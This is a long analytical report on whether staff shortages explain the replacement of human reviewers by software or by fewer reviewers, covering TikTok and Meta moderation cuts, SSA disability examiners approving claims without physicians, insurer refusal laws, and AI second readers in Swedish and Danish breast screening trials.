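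The cuts continued in 2026. On 1 July, TikTok announced plans to eliminate 667 posts in Ireland, 40% of its staff there, mostly in trust and safety (Israel, 2026, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*). It is also creating 320 new posts (The Irish Times, 2026, *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin*), for a net loss of about 300 jobs. In August, TikTok moderation staff in Tennessee learned that their office would close in October (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*).

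This time TikTok did not attribute the cuts to AI. It said it was centralising parts of its workforce in "key operating hubs", according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). Israel writes that some of the work is moving to cheaper countries. When a Dublin moderator's queue goes to someone elsewhere, a person still checks the posts, so job losses in Europe overstate the loss of human review. But software's share of removals has clearly grown. It was 86% in the figures TikTok cited to MPs in 2025 and, according to Elton, more than 97% of the 188 million videos TikTok removed worldwide in the second quarter of 2026.

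Growth in uploads may be part of the explanation. TikTok (2026) told MPs in a letter that it removed 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, or 0.5% of all those published, compared with 153 million, or 0.7%, a year earlier. These figures imply that the number of videos published rose by around 60%, from about 22 billion to 35 billion. Because TikTok rounded the percentages, the true increase could be as low as 35%. To have people review the same share of videos as before, TikTok would have needed to increase its moderation staff by a similar proportion.

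TikTok could probably have afforded some of that, since it spent $2 billion on trust and safety in 2025. It also did not tell MPs that it could not find the people. But growth like this shows why a platform may prefer software even when moderators are easy to hire, because each additional billion videos requires more moderators if people review them.

### Outside evidence on accuracy

TikTok's figures show faster moderation. Between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, the share of removed videos that it took down before anyone saw them rose from 80.1% to 93%, and the share it removed within 24 hours rose from 87.8% to 93.7%. Neither figure measures how many removals were mistakes. YouTube also removed a record number of videos in the 2020 quarter when its success rate on appeals was at its worst. TikTok's removals fell from 0.7% to 0.5% of videos, which could mean either that users broke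 the rules less often or that the software missed more.

A committee of British MPs asked TikTok for the evidence behind its London cuts. According to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025), TikTok replied that its analysis indicated a "positive impact on user safety" but did not share the data or its risk assessment. LBC reports that the MPs thought the plan contradicted TikTok's earlier emphasis on human moderators.

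Meta has published more, but outsiders cannot repeat its tests. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, responded to the March announcement in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm and coded language, and urged Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones. They gave no measurements of their own.

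Appeals could provide an independent measure of accuracy, as they did at YouTube in 2020, if people continue to decide them. If the model that removes posts is also used to decide appeals, it may repeat its mistakes, which would lower the success rate of appeals without any gain in accuracy. Meta has promised that a person will decide appeals against account closures, but has made no such promise for the removal of single posts.

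### Whether anyone failed to recruit

Neither Meta nor TikTok has said that it replaced moderators because it could not recruit them, though both had reason to mention it. Parliament was pressing TikTok to justify its cuts, and a lack of applicants would have drawn more sympathy than efficiency. Both companies were also dismissing trained people who wanted to stay, and some of them are now contesting it.

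On this evidence, none of the four limits explains the replacement. Pay was not the limit, because the companies already employed moderators who had accepted the wages. A new moderator needs only weeks of training and no licence, and no outside authority forbade hiring. The companies may well have wanted to spend less, but an operator that dismisses reviewers to save money does not have a shortage of them.

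Small languages are the most likely exception. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and can add capacity in any language as needed, while its previous methods covered about 80 languages. In a language Meta did not previously cover, the software replaces no human reviewers and may provide the first moderation its speakers have had.

A sudden rise in posts could make a platform time-limited in a language it does cover. Suppose fighting breaks out in Myanmar and reported posts in Burmese rise from 2,000 a day to 20,000. If each reviewer checks 100 posts an hour for six hours a day, the platform needs 34 reviewers instead of 4. Even if 30 Burmese speakers applied that morning, they would need several weeks of training, and the worst of the violence might be over by then. Software could start on the extra posts immediately, but the platform could still use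 its 4 reviewers, so the shortage would be a reason to add software without dismissing anyone.

Meta would also need people who read a language to test its software in that language, but far fewer than it would need to moderate around the clock. One person could check a sample of 2,000 Latvian posts in 20 hours. A platform that struggled to hire enough moderators for a language could therefore still measure how well its software worked in it. Meta has not published accuracy figures for individual languages.

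## Physicians who review disability and insurance claims

An agency or insurer short of physicians cannot train its own, as a platform short of moderators can. American disability offices and health insurers both use physicians to review files, and both have tried to use less of their time. The disability programme has the better records. SSA, which runs it, first let some offices decide claims without a physician. Congress then made physicians compulsory again, but since January 2025 SSA has let examiners approve some claims alone.

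### The medical consultant

State disability examiners normally decide claims together with a medical consultant. After the examiner collects the records, the consultant reads the file, judges how severe each impairment is and what the applicant can still do, and signs the medical part of the decision. The examiner then works out whether the applicant could do their old job or a different one with those limits. According to SSA's *The Disability Determination Services Disability Examiner, Medical Consultant, and Psychological Consultant Team* (2024), a physician must sign for physical impairments and a psychiatrist or qualified psychologist for mental ones. Examiners may decide alone in a few situations, such as when there is no medical evidence and the applicant refuses to be examined.

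Most consultants are contractors. GAO surveyed all 52 state-run offices for *Actions Needed by SSA to Ensure Disability Medical Consultants Are Properly Screened* (2021) and found that 32 used only contractors and 10 used both contractors and employees. Of these 42 offices, 19 paid contractors by the case, which rewards them for reading less of each file. GAO found medical errors in 3.7% of sampled decisions from offices that paid by the case and 3.3% from offices that paid by the hour or a salary, a difference that could be due to chance.

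### Twenty offices without compulsory signatures

In the early 1990s, SSA had more disability claims than it could handle. The Social Security Advisory Board's *The Single Decision Maker Pilot* (2015) recounts that the agency proposed 83 changes in 1994, including letting examiners decide claims without a consultant's signature. After a trial at selected offices, SSA gave ten offices this "single decisionmaker" authority in 1999 and added ten more later that year. Examiners there could choose when to involve a consultant, but consultants still had to sign childhood claims and refusals involving a mental impairment. SSA hoped the change would speed up decisions and let consultants concentrate on the hardest files.

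At the same time, the first ten offices also dropped the first stage of appeal, so applicants they refused went straight to a judge.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Single Decisionmaker Model* (2013) used a sample of 3,900 claims decided in 2011 at test offices and other offices. Most of the claims involved back disorders, the most common diagnosis.

| Back disorder claims | First ten test offices | Second ten test offices | Other offices |
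|---|---|---|---|
| Average days to a decision | 77 | 71 | 100 |
| With a consultant's signature | 87 | 90 | 100 |
| Without one | 67 | 57 | None |
| Approved at first | 34% | 25% | 31% |
| Approved after appeals | 61% | 52% | 57% |

The test offices were clearly faster, but the missing signature explains only part of the gap. The auditors did not adjust for differences between claims or offices, and examiners probably kept the easy files and passed on the difficult ones. The auditors' second sample, of kidney and urinary disorders, supports this explanation. Claims that consultants signed took 71 to 74 days in the test offices, compared with 65 days elsewhere. In a 2013 statistical study that adjusted for diagnosis and office, SSA estimated that extending the test nationwide would save about 11 days per claim.

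The effect on approvals is less clear. One group of test offices approved more claims than the other offices did, and the second group approved fewer, so differences between offices must have been larger than any effect of the signature. SSA's study estimated that the approval rate would rise by about 0.9% nationwide, or roughly 18,000 more approvals. Even that small increase would have cost far more than the physicians. SSA's chief actuary estimated that phasing out the test would save about $3.7 billion in benefits between 2015 and 2023.

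### Why the evaluation settled nothing

Whether the $3.7 billion was waste depends on whether the additional approvals were correct. SSA's studies suggested they were. The first, in 2010, found no significant effect on accuracy, and the 2013 study found fewer errors in claims that examiners decided alone.

The Social Security Advisory Board did not trust SSA's accuracy measure, which counted a decision as inaccurate only if a reviewer disagreed with its basis and the error changed the outcome. By that measure, the offices scored between 93.7% and 99.6%. SSA reported similarly high accuracy for its judges, yet a separate review body was sending back or correcting 20% to 25% of the judges' favourable decisions. The figures do not contradict each other, because that body applied a different standard, but a modest decline would probably not show up in a measure on which almost all scores are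 above 94%.

The comparison also had problems. Each office decided for itself which claims to give to a single examiner, and SSA did not adjust for examiners' experience. Examiners could also ask a consultant for advice without recording it, so some claims counted as decided without a physician had involved one. After 16 years of testing, the Board said it could not recommend extending the authority or ending it. The examiners and managers it spoke to all wanted to keep the authority, but they were not neutral, since it gave examiners more status and reduced their waiting.

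Letting examiners refuse claims alone had one drawback that did not depend on the data. On appeal, a medical consultant's signed assessment counted as a medical opinion, but an examiner's assessment had no weight as evidence. The judge therefore had less evidence to consider when an examiner had refused the claim without a consultant.

### Congress restores the signature

Congress ended the test in the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015. SSA's *Modifications to the Disability Determination Procedures* (2016) set out a gradual return to consultants, to be completed by 28 December 2018. A narrower rule, in place since 2010, ended on the same date. It had let examiners everywhere approve, but not refuse, certain claims that software had flagged as very likely to succeed. The rule had saved an average of about three days per claim with no measurable loss of accuracy.

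The change greatly increased the need for signatures in the 20 offices, where examiners had decided 55% of the sampled back claims without one. It also reduced the number of professions that could sign. In 2013, optometrists, podiatrists and speech-language pathologists could still act as consultants in their own fields. Now they, like nurse practitioners and physician assistants, may only advise because the statute bars them from signing. Congress created part of the later shortage by requiring more reviews from fewer professions.

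### Fewer consultants than before

The number of medical consultants in the state offices fell from 2,370 in fiscal 2019 to 1,994 in 2024, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General. The offices decided almost as many first applications in 2024 as in 2019, so the average per consultant rose 17%, from 949 applications to 1,106. These figures count people rather than hours, and many consultants work part-time, so the change in workload could be larger or smaller.

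The Social Security Advisory Board reports that more than half of the state directors who answered a 2022 survey said they did not have enough consultants. SSA then signed a national contract with medical professionals who could review files for any state that was short of consultants. These professionals started work in early fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023.

This shortage does not appear to be licence-limited, even though physicians cannot be trained quickly enough to meet a backlog. One office told GAO that quality fell when consultants reviewed more than six cases an hour. At that speed, the 2.2 million first applications of 2024 would take 368,000 hours, the work of about 200 full-time physicians. Even if second consultants, appeals and repeat reviews raised that number to 600, the disability offices would need less than a tenth of one per cent of the roughly one million physicians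 practising in the United States.

Pay and permission to hire are more likely limits. Officials at one office said they could not pay consultants competitively as employees under the state's salary scale. SSA's hiring freezes can stop offices from hiring consultants as well as examiners. If the office were free to double its fee, it would probably attract enough physicians within months.

### What examiners may now approve alone

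On 17 January 2025 SSA began a two-year programme called Disability Examiner Decisional Authority. Under SSA's *Temporary Instructions*, an experienced examiner can approve an adult's first application without a consultant if physical impairments alone justify approval and the applicant gets the earliest possible starting date.

Suppose a 58-year-old roofer with severe spinal damage and depression applies for benefits from March. If the records show that the spinal damage has kept him from working since then, the examiner can approve the claim and sign the medical assessment alone. A consultant must review the file if the records support only a later date, which could mean less money, if the examiner wants to refuse the claim, or if approval would depend on the depression. Examiners cannot use this authority for childhood claims, appeals or reviews of existing beneficiaries. The examiner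 needs at least 12 months' experience of deciding adult claims after training, and a manager's approval.

This is a partial removal of human checks, because the consultant no longer reviews the claim but an examiner still decides it. The examiner may use software to search the file, but no software replaces the consultant.

SSA bases the programme on section 221(h) of the Social Security Act, which requires "every reasonable effort" to have a physician or psychologist complete the medical review. SSA reads this as a duty to try. An office must show that within the previous 18 months it has:

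- raised consultants' pay towards the going rate, as far as state rules allow
- advertised through at least two channels
- carried out two recruitment activities, such as mailing licensed physicians
- offered telework, flexible hours or something similar
- asked a serving consultant to recruit colleagues

Several of these steps apply only when the office has money for hiring.

SSA justifies the authority partly by scarcity, as its instructions give an "insufficient number" of consultants as a reason for the backlog. But a shortage is not required, and an office may use the authority "regardless" of whether its recruitment succeeded. SSA's list of acceptable obstacles to recruitment includes lacking permission to hire and already being at or above full consultant capacity, so an office could qualify even if all its consultant posts were filled or SSA itself had forbidden it to hire.

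That makes the legal basis questionable. "Every reasonable effort" can reasonably be read as allowing an office to proceed without a physician when it has tried and failed to find one, but it is harder to read it as allowing an office with enough physicians to skip them. SSA's *Making disability determinations* (1987, last amended in 2017), the regulation on who decides a claim, requires a consultant and an examiner to decide together, with a few exceptions, and this is not one of them. The authority is due to expire on 16 January 2027.

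A later check partly makes up for the missing consultant, since the law requires federal staff to review at least half of all approvals before payment starts. But physicians may be getting a smaller role in that check too. Newsroom America lists a September 2026 policy that lets federal quality reviewers complete some medical assessments themselves.

### Whether this reduced the backlog

According to SSA's *A Year of Progress*, pending first applications fell from 1.27 million in 2024 to 853,000 in April 2026. In a letter to colleagues, *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program*, Ortis credits the new authority with expediting over 150,000 cases since 2025 and says decisions now arrive 40 days sooner than in January 2025.

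The timing suggests that the new authority explains little of the fall in the backlog. By late April 2025 the backlog had fallen for 44 weeks in a row, according to slides by Ortis (2025), so the decline began around June 2024. By the end of December, before any examiner could use the authority, the backlog was down to 1.11 million, and nearly two fifths of the fall to April 2026 had already happened.

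The 150,000 cases are also a small share of all claims. State offices processed 2.3 million claims in fiscal 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). At that pace, they would have decided about 3.4 million in the 18 months to July 2026, so the 150,000 make up roughly 4%. Even if each of those cases finished 38 days sooner, the largest difference the auditors found in the old test, the average wait would fall by less than 2 days out of the 40.

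Letting some claims skip a consultant may help indirectly by leaving consultants time for others. Consultants probably weren't the only bottleneck, since the number of experienced examiners was recovering at the same time and SSA had shortened the work history that examiners must check. If consultants had been the only bottleneck, the offices could have completed up to 150,000 additional claims.

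Disability claims also fell by 7% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, according to an Urban Institute analysis cited by the Miami Herald. Over a full year, that would be about 160,000 fewer claims. Each claim not filed spares an office all the work of processing it, whereas the new authority removes only one step.

The offices were also refusing more claims. The approval rate fell from 38.7% to 36%, according to *Social Security is Denying More Claims* (2025), a summary of the Urban Institute report by the law firm Midwest Disability. The new authority covers only approvals, so it can't be the direct cause. Refusals may also have moved some of the backlog into first-stage appeals. Pending appeals at that stage rose by 33,000 between October 2024 and April 2025, while pending first applications fell by 153,000.

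Two other changes came too late to explain most of the fall in the backlog. SSA can now get some medical records in seconds or minutes, but this expansion of record sharing was reported in August 2026 (Robles, *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims*, 2026). In March 2026, SSA announced that it would move reviews of existing beneficiaries from the states to a federal unit (SSA, *Social Security Administration Brings Medical Continuing Disability Reviews In-House*, 2026). By then the backlog had already fallen to about 830,000, and it has since risen slightly, even though examiners still had their new authority.

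### Laws that require a clinician to refuse

Health insurers face a similar requirement when they refuse care. In prior authorization, the insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay, as in the knee scan example. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make those decisions, and must consider the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation.

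By the end of 2025 at least four other states had passed laws on the subject: Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas. Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, while Nebraska only forbids insurers to base one solely on artificial intelligence. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover about half of older Americans, require a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise to review refusals on medical grounds. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would go further for Medicare by requiring a physician certified in the relevant specialty.

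None of this guarantees that the clinician reads the file. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged tests that did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the process sped up routine payments and did not deny anyone care because it applied only after treatment. These reviews were therefore not prior authorizations, but some patients could still have had to pay the bill.

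Refusing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and 50,000 hours at ten minutes each. The longer reviews would have occupied about 140 full-time physicians for the two months. At $150 an hour, a rate chosen only for illustration, they would have cost $7.5 million. A company that earns billions of dollars a year could have paid that, but it would probably have approved many of the claims instead, because each ten-minute review would have cost $25 and some of the tests were cheap.

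The wording of California's law should rule out signing claims in batches, because a doctor cannot consider a patient's history in a second. But the law sets no minimum review time. To check whether a review was real, a regulator would need records of how long the file was open, like those the reporters obtained from Cigna.

There are also doubts about disability consultants, though the evidence is much weaker. Under a blog post, *Disability Examiners Getting Authority To Issue Allowances Without Medical Consultant Input* (2025), an anonymous commenter who claimed to work at a state office wrote that doctors signed over 200 cases a day, spending less than two minutes on each. Another office told GAO that quality declined at about a quarter of that speed. If signing this quickly were common, it would help explain why removing the signature had so little measured effect on accuracy.

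Appeal results suggest that many refusals would be overturned if they were reviewed carefully. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2023 and won 81.7% of those appeals at least in part. People appeal the refusals they expect to overturn, and often send new documents, so the error rate for all refusals must be lower than 81.7%. Still, the rules already required a clinician to review refusals made on medical grounds.

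### Letting software approve and clinicians refuse

A disability examiner may approve some claims alone but needs a consultant to refuse one. Similarly, an insurer may let software approve requests but needs a clinician to refuse them on medical grounds. This protects applicants from mistaken refusals and saves physicians' time, though it saves less when more cases end in refusal.

KFF counted 49.8 million prior authorization decisions in Medicare Advantage in 2023. Insurers denied 3.2 million of the requests in whole or in part. The table compares these figures with the number of first applications for disability benefits in fiscal 2024, assuming ten minutes per review and 1,800 working hours a year per reviewer.

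| | Decisions | Share refused | Physicians needed to review all | Physicians needed to review refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 49.8 million | 6.4% | 4,600 | 300 |
| Disability benefits | 2.2 million | About 61% | 200 | 125 |

An asymmetric rule, which requires a physician only for refusals, reduces the physician time needed by 94% in Medicare Advantage but by less than 40% in the disability programme, even if examiners could approve every kind of claim alone. The true savings would be smaller in both, because physicians would also have to read claims that were proposed for refusal but deserved approval. If physicians overturned half of the refusals that software proposed, Medicare Advantage would need 600 physicians instead of 300.

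The rule also affects which mistakes people notice, because nobody appeals a mistaken approval. In the disability programme, federal reviewers look for mistaken approvals, and the actuary's estimate shows how expensive a small increase in them could be. An insurer pays for its own mistaken approvals and can adjust its software to approve fewer claims. It then has to pay clinicians to confirm more refusals, but each refusal costs less if they spend less time on it. An asymmetric rule therefore works well only if someone checks how long clinicians spend on each refusal.

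### Physicians taken from patients

One objection to all of these laws is that every physician an insurer hires to review files leaves one fewer to treat patients. This objection has some merit where physicians are scarce, no matter how much the insurer pays.

The shortage is much less worrying given how few physicians are needed for review. Reviewing every Medicare Advantage refusal for ten minutes would take 300 full-time physicians, or 0.03% of the profession. Some reviewers would not otherwise be treating patients. Officials at one disability office told GAO that many of their consultants were retired physicians who liked part-time or flexible work. The supply of retired physicians is limited, but they can review files long after they stop performing surgery.

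Prior authorization takes far more clinical time from the doctors who request approval than from those who review the requests. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, physicians reported an average of 39 requests a week, which took them and their staff 13 hours, or 20 minutes per request. At that rate, the 49.8 million Medicare Advantage requests took 16.6 million hours, about 30 times as long as it would take to review every refusal for ten minutes. The association campaigns against prior authorization, the physicians estimated their own hours, and much of the time was their staff's. But even if the true figure is a quarter of that, an insurer could free more time for patient care by requiring fewer requests than by dismissing its reviewers.

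A same-specialty rule could still create a shortage in small fields. Suppose a state has ten children's heart surgeons, and its insurers refuse 300 requests a year for that kind of surgery. Reviewing them would take only 50 hours a year, but some of the ten will be treating the patient or working with the surgeon who is, others will not want the job, and an urgent request may need an answer within 72 hours. Allowing surgeons licensed in other states to review the files would solve most of the problem without training more surgeons.

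## Radiologists in breast screening: replacing one of two readers

Breast screening also relies on a small specialty, and many European programmes have two radiologists look at every woman's images. Since 2021, some hospitals in Denmark and Sweden have let software replace the second radiologist for some or all of the images. One radiologist still looks at everything, so the human check is only partly removed. Researchers have tested how this change affects accuracy far more thoroughly than they have tested the replacement of moderators or medical consultants. That makes it easier to tell how much of the change was due to a shortage of reviewers and how much to the quality of the software.

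### Double reading

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes double reading as standard in most organised European programmes, including Norway's.

In Sweden, each radiologist marks the images as normal or abnormal without knowing the other's opinion. If both choose normal, the woman receives a letter saying so. If either chooses abnormal, two radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall her for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. The second reader catches cancers that the first overlooks, and the discussion reduces false alarms.

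Screening finds cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 women, so nearly all of this work is looking at healthy breasts. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* calls the task tedious and says it makes the field less attractive. Double reading may therefore slightly worsen the shortage of readers.

### The supply of radiologists

It takes over a decade to train a radiologist who can interpret mammograms, according to Medical Xpress' *First randomized trial finds AI-supported mammography screening is safe* (2023). The article gives the shortage of breast radiologists as about 50 in Sweden and 41 (8%) in the UK in 2020. Relative to population, Sweden's shortage was about eight times as large.

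More recent British figures cover radiologists of all kinds. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* estimates that the UK needs another 2,313 full-time consultants, a shortfall of 32%. The College counts 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people in the UK, 15.8 in Denmark and 27 in Sweden, but does not estimate a shortfall for Denmark or Sweden. Sweden can have so many radiologists and still be short of breast specialists partly because it screens more, inviting women every two years from age 40 to 74, whereas the UK invites them every three years from 50 to 71.

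The British shortage is mainly licence-limited. Doubling consultants' pay might lead some of the 41% who work part-time to work more, but capacity would rise by only 9% even if they all went full-time. Many doctors want to join the specialty, with 11 applicants for each first-year training post in 2025. The shortage is also partly permission-limited, since 38% of radiology departments had a recruitment freeze that year. The College campaigns for more radiologists and may set a demanding standard for how many the country needs, but the freezes and the number of applicants do not depend on that standard.

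### Evenings and weekends in Stockholm

Capio Sankt Göran, a hospital in Stockholm, invites about 80,000 women a year for screening, and 75% to 80% attend. Nicholls reports in *One AI, one radiologist* that the hospital's radiologists were working evenings and weekends to clear the backlog.

The hospital was probably short of only one or two breast radiologists. At 50 mammograms an hour, a speed that other Swedish researchers have assumed, a second reading of 62,000 mammograms takes about 1,240 hours a year. British consultants spend 48% of their time interpreting images. If the same is true in Stockholm, the second reading occupied about 1.4 of the hospital's 11 breast radiologists. Dropping it was later enough to end the out-of-hours work, so the shortage was probably no larger than that. The hospital might have attracted more radiologists with better pay, but mostly from other Swedish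 hospitals that were also short of them. Nicholls does not mention an attempt to recruit.

### Three readers for the same women

The hospital instead tested whether software could do the second reading. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, ScreenTrustCAD, which ran from April 2021 to June 2022 and included 55,581 women. Two radiologists and the software read each mammogram independently. If any of the three readings was abnormal, two radiologists discussed the case with access to the software's findings.

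Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out afterwards which cancers each combination of readers would have sent forward.

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases for discussion | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
| Women recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
| Recalled without cancer | 1,379 | 1,295 | 615 | 1,447 |
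| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |

Comparing two radiologists with one radiologist plus software on the same women is called a paired design. If the hospital had split the women into two groups, the groups could easily have differed by 20 or 30 cancers by chance. In a paired design, the difference depends only on the cancers that one method found and the other missed. The software found 19 cancers that both radiologists missed, and the second radiologist found 8 that both the first radiologist and the software missed. Replacing the second radiologist with software therefore led to a net gain of 11 cancers found.

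ScreenTrustCAD was also a non-inferiority trial, so the new method could be somewhat worse than the old one and still pass. The researchers decided in advance to accept one radiologist with AI if they could rule out a loss of more than 15% of the cancers that two radiologists find. They chose 15% because an earlier study had found that much difference in sensitivity between the best and worst quarters of radiologists. The margin is generous, at about 37 of the 250 cancers that two radiologists found, but one radiologist with AI would have passed with a much smaller one. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a 95% confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. AI alone found 2% fewer, with an interval from 7% fewer to 4% more.

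The software raised more false alarms than the radiologist it replaced, but radiologists dismissed these in discussion, and slightly fewer women had to come back. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the trial understated the software's ability, because when only the software had flagged a case, the radiologists discussing it knew that two colleagues had already seen nothing wrong.

The trial covered one hospital, one make of X-ray machine and one program, Insight MMG from the Korean company Lunit. Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs but had no role in the design or analysis. The result may also depend on which radiologist the software replaces. Sankt Göran assigned its readers according to who was free. In southern Denmark, where the second readers were more experienced, *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* used past mammograms to simulate replacing either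 the first or the second reader. Replacing the first reader kept cancer detection steady, while replacing the second reduced sensitivity by 1.5%.

### Results since June 2023

Sankt Göran replaced one of its two readers with the software in June 2023. According to Nicholls, Dembrower told a conference that recalls had since fallen by 26%, cancer detection had risen by 12.2%, and waiting queues and out-of-hours work had disappeared.

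These figures come from a talk and compare two periods, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. The 13% fall in false positives that Dembrower reported also does not quite match the other figures. Applied to the trial's rates, 26% fewer recalls and 12.2% more cancers detected would mean about a third fewer women recalled without cancer. The 13% may refer to false alarms at an earlier stage.

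### One reader for most women in Copenhagen

In November 2021, Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, began using software that estimates each woman's risk and sends low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and the rest to two. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* reports that about 70% of mammograms went to a single reader and that reading work fell by 33.5%. Halving the readings for 70% of women should reduce the work by 35%, so the region achieved almost the full reduction.

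Andreas Lauritzen and colleagues compared 60,751 women screened before the change with 58,246 screened after it. The share with a detected cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, and the share with a false positive fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Unlike in the Stockholm study, the two groups were different women screened at different times. The researchers followed them for only 180 days, which was too short to learn how many cancers the radiologists had missed.

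Some of the additional cancers detected in Copenhagen were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never spread. Finding more of these leads to more treatment, but not necessarily fewer deaths.

### Cancers between screenings

A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening appointment. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and radiologists should have seen some of them. ScreenTrustCAD could not compare the number of interval cancers with and without AI replacing a radiologist, because two radiologists and the AI read every woman's mammograms.

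The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women either to AI-supported reading or to reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. Medical Xpress reports that in an interim analysis of 80,033 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the other group, a reduction of 44%.

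*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met its standard of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. The 12% reduction cited in news reports matches the trial's numbers but could be due to chance.

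According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 instead of 93). The other 65 may be cancers that would have appeared after more than two years, in which case AI found them usefully early, but some may never have caused harm. If AI found most of them early, the AI group should have fewer cancers at later screenings.

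This uncertainty also affects the trial's headline sensitivity figures, 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Sensitivity here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found, so it rises even if the additional cancers were harmless. The interval cancers are more informative about whether one radiologist can safely replace two, and there is no sign in them that women were worse off.

### Motive and permission

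The shortage gave Sankt Göran a reason to replace one of its two readers, and the trial suggested that this was safe. Interest in replacing a reader was much older. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the evidence on whether one radiologist using an earlier kind of software was as accurate as two. Swedish programmes kept two readers for another decade. Hospitals that wanted to save radiologists' time had to wait for better software, because the earlier kind had not improved accuracy despite decades of use, according to a large study described in an editorial that RSNA cites.

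Copenhagen changed its procedure on less evidence, almost two years before either Swedish trial published results. At that time, the evidence came from tests on past mammograms. Operators partly decide for themselves how much evidence they need before removing a reader, and a shortage may lead them to accept less. Many Swedish regions had started to use AI-supported reading by 2026, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

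The UK has a severe shortage of radiologists but still uses two readers for each mammogram. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* describes a study of 115,973 past scans in which using AI as the second reader reduced the number of readings by 32%. When the researchers tried the software on current cases in London, it initially flagged more women for recall than the radiologists did.

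The National Health Service (NHS) is now running its own trial, called EDITH. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on 4 December that recruitment had begun and that nearly 700,000 women would receive invitations. According to the ISRCTN trial registry entry *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, EDITH will compare current double reading with using AI as the second reader and with using AI to sort the mammograms by risk. It will also compare their costs.

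The government's motive is much the same as Sankt Göran's. The health department hopes to free hundreds of radiologists and other specialists for other patients, according to IET's *NHS launches major trial to test AI in early breast cancer detection*. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for radiologists. To cope in the meantime, British radiology departments spent £362 million on outside companies, overtime and temporary staff in 2025. The College says that money would have paid more than 3,000 consultants.

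The comparison with Sweden is imperfect because the old figures suggest that the UK was less short of breast radiologists than of radiologists in general. Norway is a second example, though. Its programme has two radiologists read each mammogram, and *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* says this adds to the strain on radiology services. A shortage evidently makes programmes want to replace a reader, but they can tolerate the shortage for years while they wait for evidence they trust.

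Double reading was never standard in the United States, according to RSNA's *Easing Workload Pressures While Maintaining Cancer Detection Accuracy*. American radiologists recall more women than European ones do and tend to screen them more often, which may catch some of the cancers that a second reader would have found. Single reading is established practice there, so it is not evidence either way on whether a shortage removes human checks. American hospitals therefore have no second reader for AI to replace. They can add AI alongside their one radiologist, or use it to replace the only person who looks at the images.

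### If radiologists became plentiful

If the shortage of radiologists were the only reason for replacing the second reader, that reader should return once there were enough of them. Sankt Göran would have little reason to go back to two radiologists without AI, since in its trial they detected fewer cancers and recalled more women than one radiologist with AI. But it could add a second radiologist to the current pairing of one radiologist and AI. The last column of the table shows this combination.

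In the trial, that second radiologist would have found 8 more cancers among 55,581 women. At 50 mammograms an hour, the additional readings would take 1,112 hours. The 1,030 additional discussions would take about 100 hours if each lasted as long as five readings. For each additional cancer found, a radiologist would spend about 150 hours, and 19 healthy women would have to come back for more tests.

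At $150 an hour, the rate used earlier for physicians who review claims, this comes to about $23,000 per cancer, not counting the cost of the tests. Some programmes might pay that, but hospitals with more radiologists would have other uses for them, such as shortening the wait for women who already have symptoms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study, tested AI as an addition to double reading instead of a replacement.

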